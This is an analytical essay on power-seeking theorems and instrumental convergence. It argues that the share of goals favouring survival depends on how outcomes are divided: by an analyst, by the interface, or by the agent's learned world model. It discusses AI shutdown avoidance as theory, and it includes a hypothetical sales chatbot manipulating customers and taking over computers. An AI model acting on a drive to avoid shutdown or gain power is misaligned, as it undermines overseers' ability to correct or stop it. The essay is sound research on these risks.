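# Whether an AI system's own learned world model decides which outcomes count as distinct in arguments about instrumental convergence

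## How arguments about "most goals" count outcomes

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain subgoals, such as staying operational, are useful means to a wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent values for their own sake. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it has been destroyed, so an agent with either goal has a reason to stay in working order. The best-known statements of the idea are by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other proposed subgoals: keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and keeping options open.

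The claim that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown is attractive because it seems to give a reason to expect a future AI system to avoid shutdown, even if nobody knows what the system will want. Turner (2022) uses the claim in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who propose simply switching off an AI that misbehaves. According to Turner, the vast majority of objectives give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown.

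These arguments depend heavily on what "most" means. There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can count them individually. The formal arguments instead start from a fixed list of outcomes, where an outcome is a situation, or a course of events, to which a goal assigns a single value. The method is to assign values to the outcomes, shuffle those values in every possible way, and check how often staying alive is the best choice. The result can depend on how many outcomes are on the list and which of them each choice can lead to.

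### Markov decision processes

The best-known of these arguments uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem with states, actions and a rule for moving between states. The rule gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, based only on the current state and action. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, each arrangement of the tiles is a state and each slide is an action.

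A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the total reward it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Only the next step matters much when γ is near 0, while the distant future dominates when γ is near 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Such models usually represent shutdown or death as a terminal state, which every action leads back to.

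Without a reward function, a model of an environment describes what can happen but specifies no goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) hold this description fixed, vary the reward function, and prove which actions tend to be optimal.

### The theorem

Turner and colleagues compare actions by the options each leaves open. They represent an option by its visit distribution, the discounted time a policy spends in each state. Two policies with the same visit distribution earn the same total reward under every reward function, so no goal expressed as a reward function can favour one over the other.

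In the paper's running example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a terminal state. Each room has an entrance and two corners. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in either corner. In the left-hand room it can settle in only one, and must leave the other immediately after entering it. If we swap the names of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right, where it can also settle in the second corner. In the paper's terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left.

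A permutation of a reward function keeps the same numbers but changes which states get them, and the function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a relabelled copy of the set another action leads to. Then, by the theorem, every reward function's orbit has at least as many permutations that make the first action optimal over the second as the other way round. This requires that the relabelling only swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, and that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions now. If the first action also offers an extra option that is the single best one for some reward function, the same claim with the two actions swapped is false.

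The proof starts with a reward function that makes left strictly better than right. Swapping its rewards according to the relabelling makes right strictly better than left. Different starting functions give different swapped ones, so the functions that make left better can never outnumber those that make right better. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, which the larger set of options cannot lose. They add in a footnote that the vote gives every permutation equal weight, and whether that justifies claims about probability is a separate question.

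A second part of the result concerns power, which Turner and colleagues treat as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula for the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the optimal value, the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s under the reward function R. E averages over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution, so a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just by being in s, whatever it does next. The total would usually grow without bound as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front rescales it to make power a weighted average of future rewards.

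If each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the terminal state has power 1/2, the average of one reward, because the agent has no choice there. A right-hand corner has power 2/3, the expected maximum of two rewards. The left-hand corner where the agent can stay is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because the agent can visit the other corner only every second step. Under a similar side condition, the action with the larger set of options also leads to at least as much power for at least half of the orbit.

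Turner and colleagues show that it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. They construct a small environment in which one route leads to power 3/4 and another to power 2/3, yet the second route is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful route is a detour for most reward functions.

### Pac-Man and the six orderings

The symmetry the theorem requires is hard to find in realistic environments, so for the video game Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues use a related result about average reward, which depends only on the states an agent keeps visiting in the long run. They keep the game's dynamics but discard its usual score. In their example, a ghost stands to the left of the player. Going left leads only to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of other long-run destinations open. Under most permutations of a reward function, the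 best destination is therefore not immediate death.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) mainly aim to show that agents need not be optimal to tend to seek power. They reduce the case to three final outcomes: death by the ghost, eating a cherry, and eating an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Choice favoured |
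|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Survival |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Survival |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Survival |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Survival |

Four of the six goals favour survival. This holds for any three different values, because only the outcome with the highest value matters, and two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive. Each goal that favours death can be turned into two that favour survival, one by swapping the values of ghost and cherry and the other by swapping those of ghost and apple. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if one set of options contains n copies of another, at least n times as many members of each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller, so the tendency gets stronger as n grows.

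### Splitting the death outcome

Now suppose "game over" is several states, perhaps because the final screen depends on where the ghost catches Pac-Man, and the player can pick the spot. With k variants of death, there are k + 2 outcomes. Across all orderings of distinct values, each outcome ranks highest equally often, so a share 2/(k + 2) of the orderings favours survival.

If an agent can survive to reach a cherry or an apple, or die in one of k distinct ways, a survival outcome ranks highest in 2/(k + 2) of the possible orderings. That share is 2/3 at k = 1 and 1/2 at k = 2, where the argument for survival no longer holds. At k = 3 it is 2/5: of the 120 orderings of five distinct values, 48 favour survival and 72 favour death. The power comparison also reverses once there are more than two variants of death. With independent, evenly spread rewards, a state from which the agent can step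 into any of n final states has power n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for the two fruits and 3/4 for three variants of death. Merging outcomes lowers their share of the orderings. If cherry and apple count as one outcome called "alive" and there is a single death, survival ranks highest in only half the orderings.

The ghost is as deadly as before and the maze has not changed, but the set of possible goals has. Many goals can now rank one way of dying above another, because there are three death outcomes instead of one. An agent with such a goal may go left to get the "game over" screen it prefers. That goal is no more arbitrary than most others in the orbit, which were never supposed to be sensible.

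A more detailed description of death reverses the count only where it gives the agent extra options. Suppose going left leads to one of two variants of death, and a coin toss decides which. Going left is then a single option, a lottery over two outcomes, while surviving lets the agent choose between two outcomes. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Survival has the higher expected value in 16 of these, death has the higher expected value in 4, and the two tie in 4. If the agent can also choose between the variants of death, the split is 12 to 12.

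Alexander Turner's blog post *MDPs are not subjective* discusses an early objection to the power-seeking theorems, that what looks like one state might be a million states that seem similar to us, in which case optimal policies would tend to head for it. The post's example is a Pac-Man game with five googolplex versions of death by the red ghost. Turner agrees that if reward functions could distinguish that many versions, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once, but he denies that reward functions can do so in the actual game. Another objection in the post concerns a student who writes up every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's text, no two courses of action ever lead to the same state. The diagram of possible futures then becomes a regularly branching tree, and every state has equal power.

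Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, changes the environment rather than its description. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in the two rooms, so by the theorem most permutations favour entering it. Thorstad then argues that either agents would go to Dreamland, which would make it an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, or a sophisticated agent would find Dreamland's states much alike and value them alike. He is sympathetic to the second answer but thinks it gives up the counting argument, since we could no longer infer much about what the agent does from the number of states. That seems too quick, because one could still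 count states after merging those the agent treats as alike, though somebody would have to say which states those are.

Tarsney argues that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose survival if every lottery over outcomes that is available after death is also available to a surviving agent, and the survivor has others besides. This argument relies on one set of options including the other, rather than on counting or relabelling outcomes. Tarsney supports this inclusion, "with a modicum of idealization", by supposing that a surviving agent could bring about the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. That holds only if a world with an idle agent and a world with a destroyed agent count as the same outcome. If outcomes are divided finely enough to separate them, the inclusion fails, so this argument also presupposes a view about which differences matter.

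### Whose division of the world?

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, has a standard tool for stating such a view, called a state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a function φ that maps detailed states to coarser ones. Detailed states with the same coarse state count as one. In the smaller MDP that results, the reward of a coarse state is a weighted sum of the rewards of the detailed states it covers. If two "game over" screens with rewards 10 and 0 merge with equal weight, the merged state has reward 5, and the difference between them is lost. In Pac-Man, the share returns to 2/3 if φ sends all k deaths to one state, and stays at 2/(k + 2) if φ keeps them apart.

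When the goal is known, a reasonable test for choosing φ is model-irrelevance, which allows two states to be merged only if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each coarse state. This test can't settle which φ to use for "most goals", because it takes the reward function as given, while the count covers all permutations of that function. Unless all the rewards are equal, any two states get different rewards under some permutation, so the division into outcomes has to come from something other than the goals.

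The agent's own world model might determine which outcomes count as distinct. A world model is the internal representation a trained system uses to track its situation and predict what follows from its actions. Its ontology is the set of states, objects and features that it can represent as different. A trained network does contain something of this form. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the features a neural network computes from its input can be read as a state abstraction, with the remaining layers estimating value from those features. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may come to pursue internally represented goals over its own model of the environment. An agent with such goals could not value two deaths differently if its model represented them identically, even if a programmer could find many differences between the screens.

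## Who decides what counts as one state: the modeller, the interface or the agent

### Three ways to divide an environment

An environment is always in some exact situation, such as the full contents of the computer's memory for a video game, or the arrangement of everything around it for a robot. A list of states comes from a rule about which exact situations count as the same, and that rule could come from the modeller, the interface or the agent.

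The analyst's description is a list of states a person draws up to reason about a system. Two situations count as the same state if the analyst gives them the same name. Tarsney, for example, draws finite decision trees and attaches value only to the final outcomes, while Turner and colleagues let an agent move through a finite set of states forever. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to either list.

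The interface encoding is the format in which designers pass observations to a system and receive actions from it. If this encoding decides what counts as one state, two situations are the same state when the system gets the same input in both. If a single input leaves out something relevant, the comparison has to cover the whole sequence of inputs and actions so far.

With the learned world model, two situations are the same state if the trained system represents them identically.

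*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees observations rather than the full state. It removes the reward and the discount rate and adds a set of internal states for the agent. The resulting formalism separates the environment's state, the agent's observation and the agent's internal state, and any of the three could be used to define the list of outcomes.

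A world model is often coarser than the interface because it discards detail, but it can also be finer. For example, a card player sees the same card back whether the opponent holds an ace or a king, but can represent both hands and prefer one of them.

The three divisions can differ widely in a text game. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of TextWorld, in which an agent types a command such as "go south" and reads a reply such as "You are in front of a garden". The reply describes only part of the game's true state, which is hidden from the agent. The agent's record is the task followed by every command and reply.

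Suppose a game of this kind ends when the player takes an apple, takes a loaf of bread, or enters a well and dies. The game accepts one wording for taking each food but four for entering the well. An analyst would probably list three outcomes. The interface produces six, because the transcript includes the exact command. A trained system might ignore the wording and represent both the apple and the loaf as food, which leaves two outcomes, getting food and dying.

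| Source of the division | Survival outcomes | Death outcomes | Share of orderings favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's description | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Interface encoding | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Learned world model | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The game is the same in all three rows, but most goals favour survival in one, most favour death in another, and goals are evenly split in the third.

### Turner's case for the interface

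Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* also appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In the post, Turner explains why he no longer thinks the power-seeking theorems depend on subjective modelling choices.

The argument starts with what a policy is in practice: a function that takes an observation and returns an action, or a probability for each action. Designers have to decide what form the observations take, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and what the actions are, such as numbers from 1 to 10 that go to a robot's motors or to the computer running the game. If what the system sees next depends only on what it sees now and on its latest action, the observations already meet the definition of states in an MDP, and the workings of the game supply the transitions. The encodings and the dynamics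 together fix everything in the MDP except the reward, so the modeller has nothing left to choose.

On this view, "the red ghost is 5 googolplex states" is a checkable claim about the inputs the system receives, and it is false. There are fewer than 10^17,000 possible images of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, while a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

The objection does not need such a large number. In the version of Pac-Man with two fruits, three variants of death were enough to reverse the count, and a designer could easily add more. Many arcade games let a player enter three initials next to a score. If the "game over" screen did this, each way of dying would lead to 17,576 different screens, and only about 1 in 8,800 orderings would favour survival. Turner's concession about 5 googolplex deaths applies equally to these screens.

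In Thorstad's Dreamland, the designers supply the extra states. If each sheep the agent counts there produces a different input, the interface view implies that most permutations favour entering Dreamland. Defenders of this view can't reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are much alike, because that reply depends on how the agent represents the sheep, and the interface view counts only differences in input.

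Turner ignores the possibility that the computer running Pac-Man breaks down, which he doesn't think is worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. He suggests in passing that his claim also holds for partially observable environments. In the comments he adds that by "model" he means the environment's states and transitions, not an agent's world model "over which it may have an objective function".

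### The action log

The post quotes a commenter called Ofer, who came up with the example of the student whose blog nobody reads. In the thread, Ofer generalises the example by adding to any environment a log that records every action and affects nothing else. As with the blog, different sequences of actions then always end in different states. If the same number of actions is available at every step, the possible futures form a regular tree.

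Suppose an agent makes three choices in a row, each between two actions. One of the first two actions shuts it down, after which its other choices change nothing. If it stays on, each combination of the remaining choices leads to a different place. Without a log, it stays on in four outcomes and shuts down in one, so staying on is best under 4/5 of the orderings. If a log keeps recording its choices after shutdown, there are four outcomes on each side, and the share drops to 1/2.

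In an endless regular tree, all states also have equal power if their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, because every state has an identical tree below it. In a tree that stops after a fixed number of steps, this holds only for states at the same depth, but that is enough to remove the difference in power between staying on and shutting down.

Ofer argues that nobody may need to add the log, because it is enough if the whole sequence of past actions can be inferred from the current state. In a deterministic, time-reversible environment, one can infer the previous state from the present one, then the action that connected them, and so on back to the beginning, except where several actions would have produced the same next state. Ofer thinks environments as complex as the real world could plausibly meet this condition, for example if a state gives the position of every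 atom. Even video from a security camera in a robot's room might serve as the log.

Turner replies that once the robot is dead, it can't influence what a camera records, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies in that case. Ofer's imagined log, by contrast, keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent, which Turner calls supernatural. Ofer answers that "dead" could mean that the robot is in a sealed box, where its commands still have effects but nothing outside the box changes.

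The sealed box makes the mathematics work, but it isn't much like being switched off, because a system without power issues no commands that could be recorded or later inferred from the positions of atoms. Ofer concedes near the start of the thread that the argument doesn't apply to environments where the agent can lose its ability to influence anything. An ordinary log, which stops at shutdown, can strengthen the case for survival. Suppose the four combinations of choices in the example lead to only two different places. Without a log, 2/3 of the orderings favour staying on. If the log records only the choices of an agent that is still running, there are again four outcomes from staying on and one from shutdown, and the share rises to 4/5.

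Turner also has an answer that works even for the supernatural log. He agrees that most goals over the enlarged states favour no particular action. But the log only adds new goals to the original ones. Each original goal still makes sense in the enlarged environment, where it gives the same reward whatever the log contains. The best behaviour for each is therefore the same as before, so 4/5 of the original orderings still favour staying on.

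Many of the new goals are strange. A reward function over the enlarged states can assign 1 if the log begins with a chosen list of actions and 0 otherwise, so any behaviour is easy to reward. Turner invites Ofer to try this without a log, by writing a reward function over Pac-Man's ordinary states for which the best policy starts by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist, but they seem harder to specify.

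Ofer finds it implausible that a log of the agent's actions could make instrumental convergence disappear. The log affects nothing and is a tiny part of the environment, so he sees no reason for it to change what most goals favour. Turner says that the log matters because of its structure, regardless of its size, since the enlarged state splits cleanly into a record of actions and everything else.

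The two agree on nearly all of the mathematics, and both suggest giving simpler goals more weight, but they still disagree about which goals "most" refers to. With identical dynamics, the share is 4/5 if goals must ignore the log and 1/2 if they may depend on it. Turner is probably right that realistic goals would ignore a log of this kind. But the interface encoding doesn't support him, because if designers include the log in the system's input, states that differ only in their logs are different states by his own account.

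### The sales chatbot

Ofer's real-world example of this structure is a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Each episode is a single exchange with a customer, and the state is all the text either has written so far. If the state also includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing can stop the chatbot from adding text, and all states have equal power.

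Turner accepts this and sees no problem, since he doesn't think any subgoal is useful for most goals in that setting. Ofer objects that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answers that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that Ofer has, without saying so, replaced an environment made of text with one that includes the wider world. The second environment has different states and transitions, so it needs its own calculation of power.

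Ofer and Turner have been discussing different examples, and Ofer takes the blame for the misunderstanding. In Ofer's intended version, a state gives the location of every atom in an Earth-like world, the chatbot's messages appear in that world as if by magic, and the reward is the money the customer pays. An optimal policy might then write a message that leads to the takeover of most of the world's computers. Turner doesn't deny that one reward function could have this result, but asks why most would. Nothing that happens in this imagined world can stop the messages from appearing, so the agent never gains or loses any choices, just as if it were filling a row of blank slots with strings.

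Turner is right about the counting, but he also writes that the agent in the text environment isn't concerned with real-world resources "because it isn't modelling them". That is true by definition if the environment is made only of text, but whether it is true of a trained chatbot is an empirical question. A customer's replies depend partly on how much money they have and whether they trust the seller. A chatbot that predicts those replies well would benefit from representing money and trust, even though its input is only text. Its goals might then be about money, in which case its outcomes would be amounts of money rather than strings. Turner allows for this when he adds that his conclusion about the text environment "says nothing about learned optimizer risks", meaning the risks from a trained system that pursues its own goals.

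Ofer made the messages appear by magic to avoid having to specify the transition rule for when the computer running the agent is down. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general problem that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment and able to act on it from outside.

The interface view is hard to apply to shutdown, the case that matters most. A program playing Pac-Man can receive the "game over" screen as an input, because the ghost kills the character and leaves the program running. A chatbot whose server has lost power receives nothing, so none of its inputs represents being shut down. An analyst could add one state for "no further input", or could count every transcript that might come before shutdown as a separate outcome. These choices give very different counts, and the encoding doesn't determine which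 is right.

### Who chooses the interface?

Another commenter, Adam Shimi, agrees with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. Shimi accepts that the MDP follows once designers have chosen an interface, but replies that this "just means the subjectivity comes from the choice of the interface". Pac-Man could have only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. With only one survival outcome and one death outcome, moving away from the ghost would no longer count as seeking power.

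Shimi proposes balancing simplicity against performance, since a model with fewer states is easier to use but one with more states can capture subtler cases. The three-state version of Pac-Man performs too poorly, because a player that can't tell one living position from another will play badly. Ofer's log isn't simple enough. Shimi doubts that there is one perfect encoding, but expects reasonable encodings to classify mostly the same actions as power-seeking.

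Turner replies that he doesn't need a unique encoding. To predict what future agents will do, he would take the underlying environment, consider the encodings that designers might supply, choose a distribution over goals for each, and apply the theorems. Someone who says that the MDP is really different must then be disagreeing about the dynamics or claiming that designers will supply a different encoding. Turner also finds it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but he doesn't defend that claim in the post.

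This answers the charge of subjectivity fairly well. An engineer chooses the voltage of a power supply, but once it is built, the voltage is a fact that anyone can measure. A future system's encoding is the same kind of fact, even if we are uncertain about it now.

For language models, however, knowing how the system works doesn't settle which decision process to write down. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a special end token leads to a terminal state. *CPGD* (2025) notes that researchers also widely use a response-level version, in which the whole response is one action and the episode then ends. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning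 for LLMs*, say that training a model to give single responses that people prefer fits this one-step process. For models that use tools and act over many steps, they use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the model's observations may not reveal the full state of the world.

The token-level and response-level versions can express the same goals over complete responses, but they differ in when the agent chooses. In the token-level version, an unfinished response keeps many complete responses open, whereas the response-level version has only one choice, so no action can keep anything open for later. Turner could reasonably answer that the model physically produces one token at a time, which favours the token-level version. That answer doesn't help with the POMDP, where a goal can depend on the state of the world behind the text, because the format of the text doesn't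 specify which world states there are.

Shimi also has a practical objection. If people can learn the structure of the MDP only by observing whether optimal agents seek power, they can't use the theory to avoid building agents that do. In the worst case, the test itself would let an agent take over the world. Turner answers that no test is needed, because the dynamics and the encodings determine the MDP and designers can inspect both in advance. He also finds it interesting that an agent's behaviour could be evidence about its encoding.

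Turner's answer works for the interface, because designers specify the input format before training starts, but not for a learned world model, which exists only after training. Researchers who want to count outcomes by the system's own representation have to train the system first and then find out what it represents. They may be able to do this without giving the system any real power, but they lose much of the early warning that Shimi wanted from the theory.

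### Raw text and pixels

Turner's argument is most convincing for a simple game in which one screen shows everything relevant. A single message or camera image usually doesn't, so the system also needs a record of what came before. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines this record as the list of all past observations and actions through the latest observation, and the agent chooses its next action from the whole list. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes a chat history that grows by one action and one new state each turn. Language-model agents therefore already have something like Ofer's action log in their input, although theirs ends when the system stops running.

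If every different transcript counts as a different outcome, most goals favour writing something over stopping at once. Han and Hu's token process illustrates this. Suppose a model has two ordinary tokens and an end token, and can write at most three ordinary tokens before it has to stop. It has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible complete responses, only one of which is empty, so 14/15 of the possible orderings of these responses rank a non-empty one first. With 50,000 ordinary tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are more than 10^4,698 complete responses, and stopping at once is best in fewer than 1 in 10^4,698 of the orderings.

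When each transcript counts as a distinct outcome, the counting argument implies overwhelming convergence on continuing to write. This is not evidence that a language model would resist being switched off, because the count favours longer responses regardless of their effects in the world. Any two unfinished responses of the same length have the same number of possible continuations, even if one is gibberish and the other is a plan to copy the model to another computer.

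Pixels create a similar problem. A robot can choose where to point its camera just before it shuts down, and the interface view counts the final image from each angle as a separate outcome. Random noise also makes two photographs of the same room different, but the robot can't choose the noise, so it only turns the result of each option into a lottery and adds no new options.

Shuffling the values also turns sensible goals into strange ones. In the game with the well, a sensible goal might give the apple a value of 2, the loaf 1, and death 0 however the player words the command. The interface separates six outcomes, so these values can be assigned in 30 ways. All four wordings of death have the same value in only 2 of the 30, and survival is the best choice in both. In 20 of the 30, the best choice is to enter the well using one particular wording.

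Turner is right that a reward function that takes only the system's inputs can't distinguish situations that produce the same input, and this is enough to dismiss the 5 googolplex ghosts. But a goal needn't distinguish every pair of situations that produce different inputs. Turner acknowledges in the thread that people may usually express reward functions through features or abstractions, and says he isn't considering such practical limits.

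In Pac-Man the gap may be small enough to ignore. For a system that reads and writes text, every paraphrase or extra comma creates a different input, and nearly all of these differences would be irrelevant to a plausible goal. An analyst can't tell from the input format which differences are irrelevant, because that depends on what the system computes from its input.

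## The case for using the agent's own world model

A system's goals can depend only on what it computes from its input. If the player in the text game represents the apple and the loaf only as food, none of its goals can rank the apple above the loaf, even though the game's replies name both. This suggests that the system's own world model, rather than the format of its input, should determine which outcomes count as distinct.

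### The argument step by step

1. A system's choices depend on how it evaluates the outcomes it predicts.
2. What it evaluates is its own representation of each outcome.
3. It must therefore give the same value to outcomes that it represents identically.
4. So the outcomes to count are those that its world model separates.

Premise 3 has an exact form. Let φ(s) be the system's representation of a detailed situation s. This φ is a state abstraction, but the system's training fixes it instead of an analyst. If a function U gives each representation a value, the system's value for the situation itself is

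V(s) = U(φ(s))

In mathematical terms, V factors through φ, which means that if φ(s) = φ(s′), then V(s) = V(s′), whatever U is. Premise 3 therefore follows logically from premise 2. Anyone who rejects it has to dispute an earlier premise or the way the argument uses the word "value".

A system that is unsure what will happen predicts a probability for each representation z. The value of an action a is the sum of P(z | a) × U(z) over all z. These probabilities come from the system's own model, so if the model wrongly predicts that a dead switch opens a door, the system will choose as though it could reach the rooms behind the door. The world model therefore supplies both the list of outcomes and the agent's view of which outcomes each action leads to.

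Using the system's own model can change the count substantially. When Pac-Man's "game over" screen included three initials, almost every ordering favoured death. If the system's model ignores the initials and represents every death the same way, no U can rank one of these screens above another, and the share of orderings favouring survival returns to 2/3, however many screens there are.

### Where the view comes from

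*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2012, submitted in 2011) proposed an early form of the idea to solve a different problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that many agents would choose to deceive themselves if they had a "delusion box", a device that alters observations before they reach the agent. Suppose an agent values an observed reward, which is always 1 inside the box and averages r outside it. If the agent gives probability P to the box's existence, using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore worth more when P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.91 when r is 0.9.

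Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then evaluates the model. He illustrates this with his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from his mental model, since he can't see or hear them. In his formula, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

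u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here q is the most probable model given the history, z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states, and the sum runs over all such sequences. An agent with this kind of utility can tell a real success from a faked one that looks the same, because its model includes the fact that it switched the box on.

The formula doesn't fully match premise 3, because u_q takes the raw history h as well as the internal states z. Two histories with the same internal states could still get different values unless the utility ignores h. Hibbard also describes an agent whose designers write its utility function, whereas the counting arguments are mostly about goals that a system picks up in training.

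Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define goals in a way that covers learned ones. On their definition, a policy has internally represented goals if it regularly predicts what its possible behaviours would lead to and chooses those that should bring about outcomes it favours. This definition is close to premise 1. Their example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. The first estimates the current latent state, an internal summary of the situation, from all past observations and actions. The second predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The third predicts reward from the latent state alone.

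To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the most promising sequences. The reward model never receives the camera image, so by design, PlaNet's values depend only on its latent state. But Ngo and colleagues would call PlaNet's favoured outcomes goals only if its reward model had learned robust representations of them, and they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

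The same paper suggests an advantage of the world-model view over the interface view, which has no obvious place for a chatbot's shutdown. Ngo and colleagues say a capable policy might know and use the fact that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware. A system that knows this can represent being switched off without ever observing it. Without that knowledge, it may represent a power cut and a customer closing the window as the same event, the end of the conversation, and so be unable to prefer one to the other.

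Turner eventually came to a similar view. In an online exchange about his power-seeking theorems, Richard Ngo argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the best policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and need infinite computation. Ngo also argued that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions people might write. Turner disagreed, comparing his theorems to a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model to be made more realistic later. In a later comment, he wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for things like "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", rather than for optimal policies.

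The comment doesn't include the date he changed his mind, but his public work suggests a rough one. In a September interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he discussed two papers, including *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli warned in a footnote that reward modifies a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

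Using the agent's own world model moves the list of outcomes from the interface, where Turner had put it in his debate with Ofer, to the agent. The mathematics allows this. Turner and Tadepalli say that an outcome could be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item, and a list of internal representations would work equally well. They also speculate that training with different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. That speculation is about the goals the agent could have had, not about what its model can represent.

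### Three partitions

A partition sorts situations into groups, with each situation in exactly one group. At least three partitions could be meant by "the outcomes that matter to the agent":

- The **representable partition** puts two situations in the same group if the world model can't represent them as different.
- The **valued partition** puts them together if the agent's present goal gives them the same value.
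- The **trainable partition** puts them together if no goal that training could have produced would treat them differently.

Hibbard gives an example in which an agent's model distinguishes more states than its goal does. The environment model may have a huge number of internal states, while the utility depends on a single variable that is either true or false. His sum then reduces to two terms, one for each value of the variable.

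Suppose Pac-Man can eat a cherry, eat an apple, or die in one of three places, and the agent's world model represents these as five different outcomes. The agent cares only about eating the cherry. Its designers might have rewarded apples instead, but they would never have rewarded dying in one place more than dying in another.

| Partition | Groups | Share of orderings favouring survival |
|---|---|---|
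| Representable | Cherry, apple, and three separate deaths | 2/5 |
| Valued | Cherry, and everything else | 1/2, with a tie in the other half |
| Trainable | Cherry, apple, and death | 2/3 |

The tie arises because "everything else" includes both eating an apple and dying. If that group has the higher value, the agent can get that value by doing either.

We can't use the valued partition to support a claim about most goals, because it changes with the goal. An agent that wanted any fruit would have a different partition. If we already know that this agent wants a cherry, we can conclude directly that it will avoid the ghost.

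The representable partition doesn't change with the goal, and it is the partition used in step 4. But premise 3 only rules out goals that separate outcomes the model merges. It leaves open whether goals use every distinction the model makes. A person can tell thousands of shades of green apart without preferring any of them to another. To get from premise 3 to step 4, we need to add that the agent could just as well have cared about any distinction in its model.

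A claim about most goals is about goals the system might have had, so it needs the trainable partition. Thorstad interprets the permutations similarly. He thinks the most natural reading is that an agent that seeks shutdown is lucky to do so, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permuted goals that would lead it to avoid shutdown.

If the world model stays fixed, the trainable partition can't be finer than the representable one. But different training could have produced a different world model. If designers had rewarded Pac-Man for dying in one corner of the maze, a network that otherwise ignored where he died would probably have learned to represent the location. The finished system's φ doesn't limit goals of that kind. This is a serious gap in the argument, though it matters less if the world model forms before the goals do. Ngo and colleagues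 assume that developers first train a large model to predict data and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. In that case, a different reward during fine-tuning might change the goals but leave most of the world model unchanged.

Even the right partition doesn't show which goals are possible. In the Pac-Man example, every goal the designers might have trained is for a cherry or an apple, so all of them favour survival. Under the trainable partition, the share of orderings that favour survival is still only 2/3, because the count includes orderings that rank death first.

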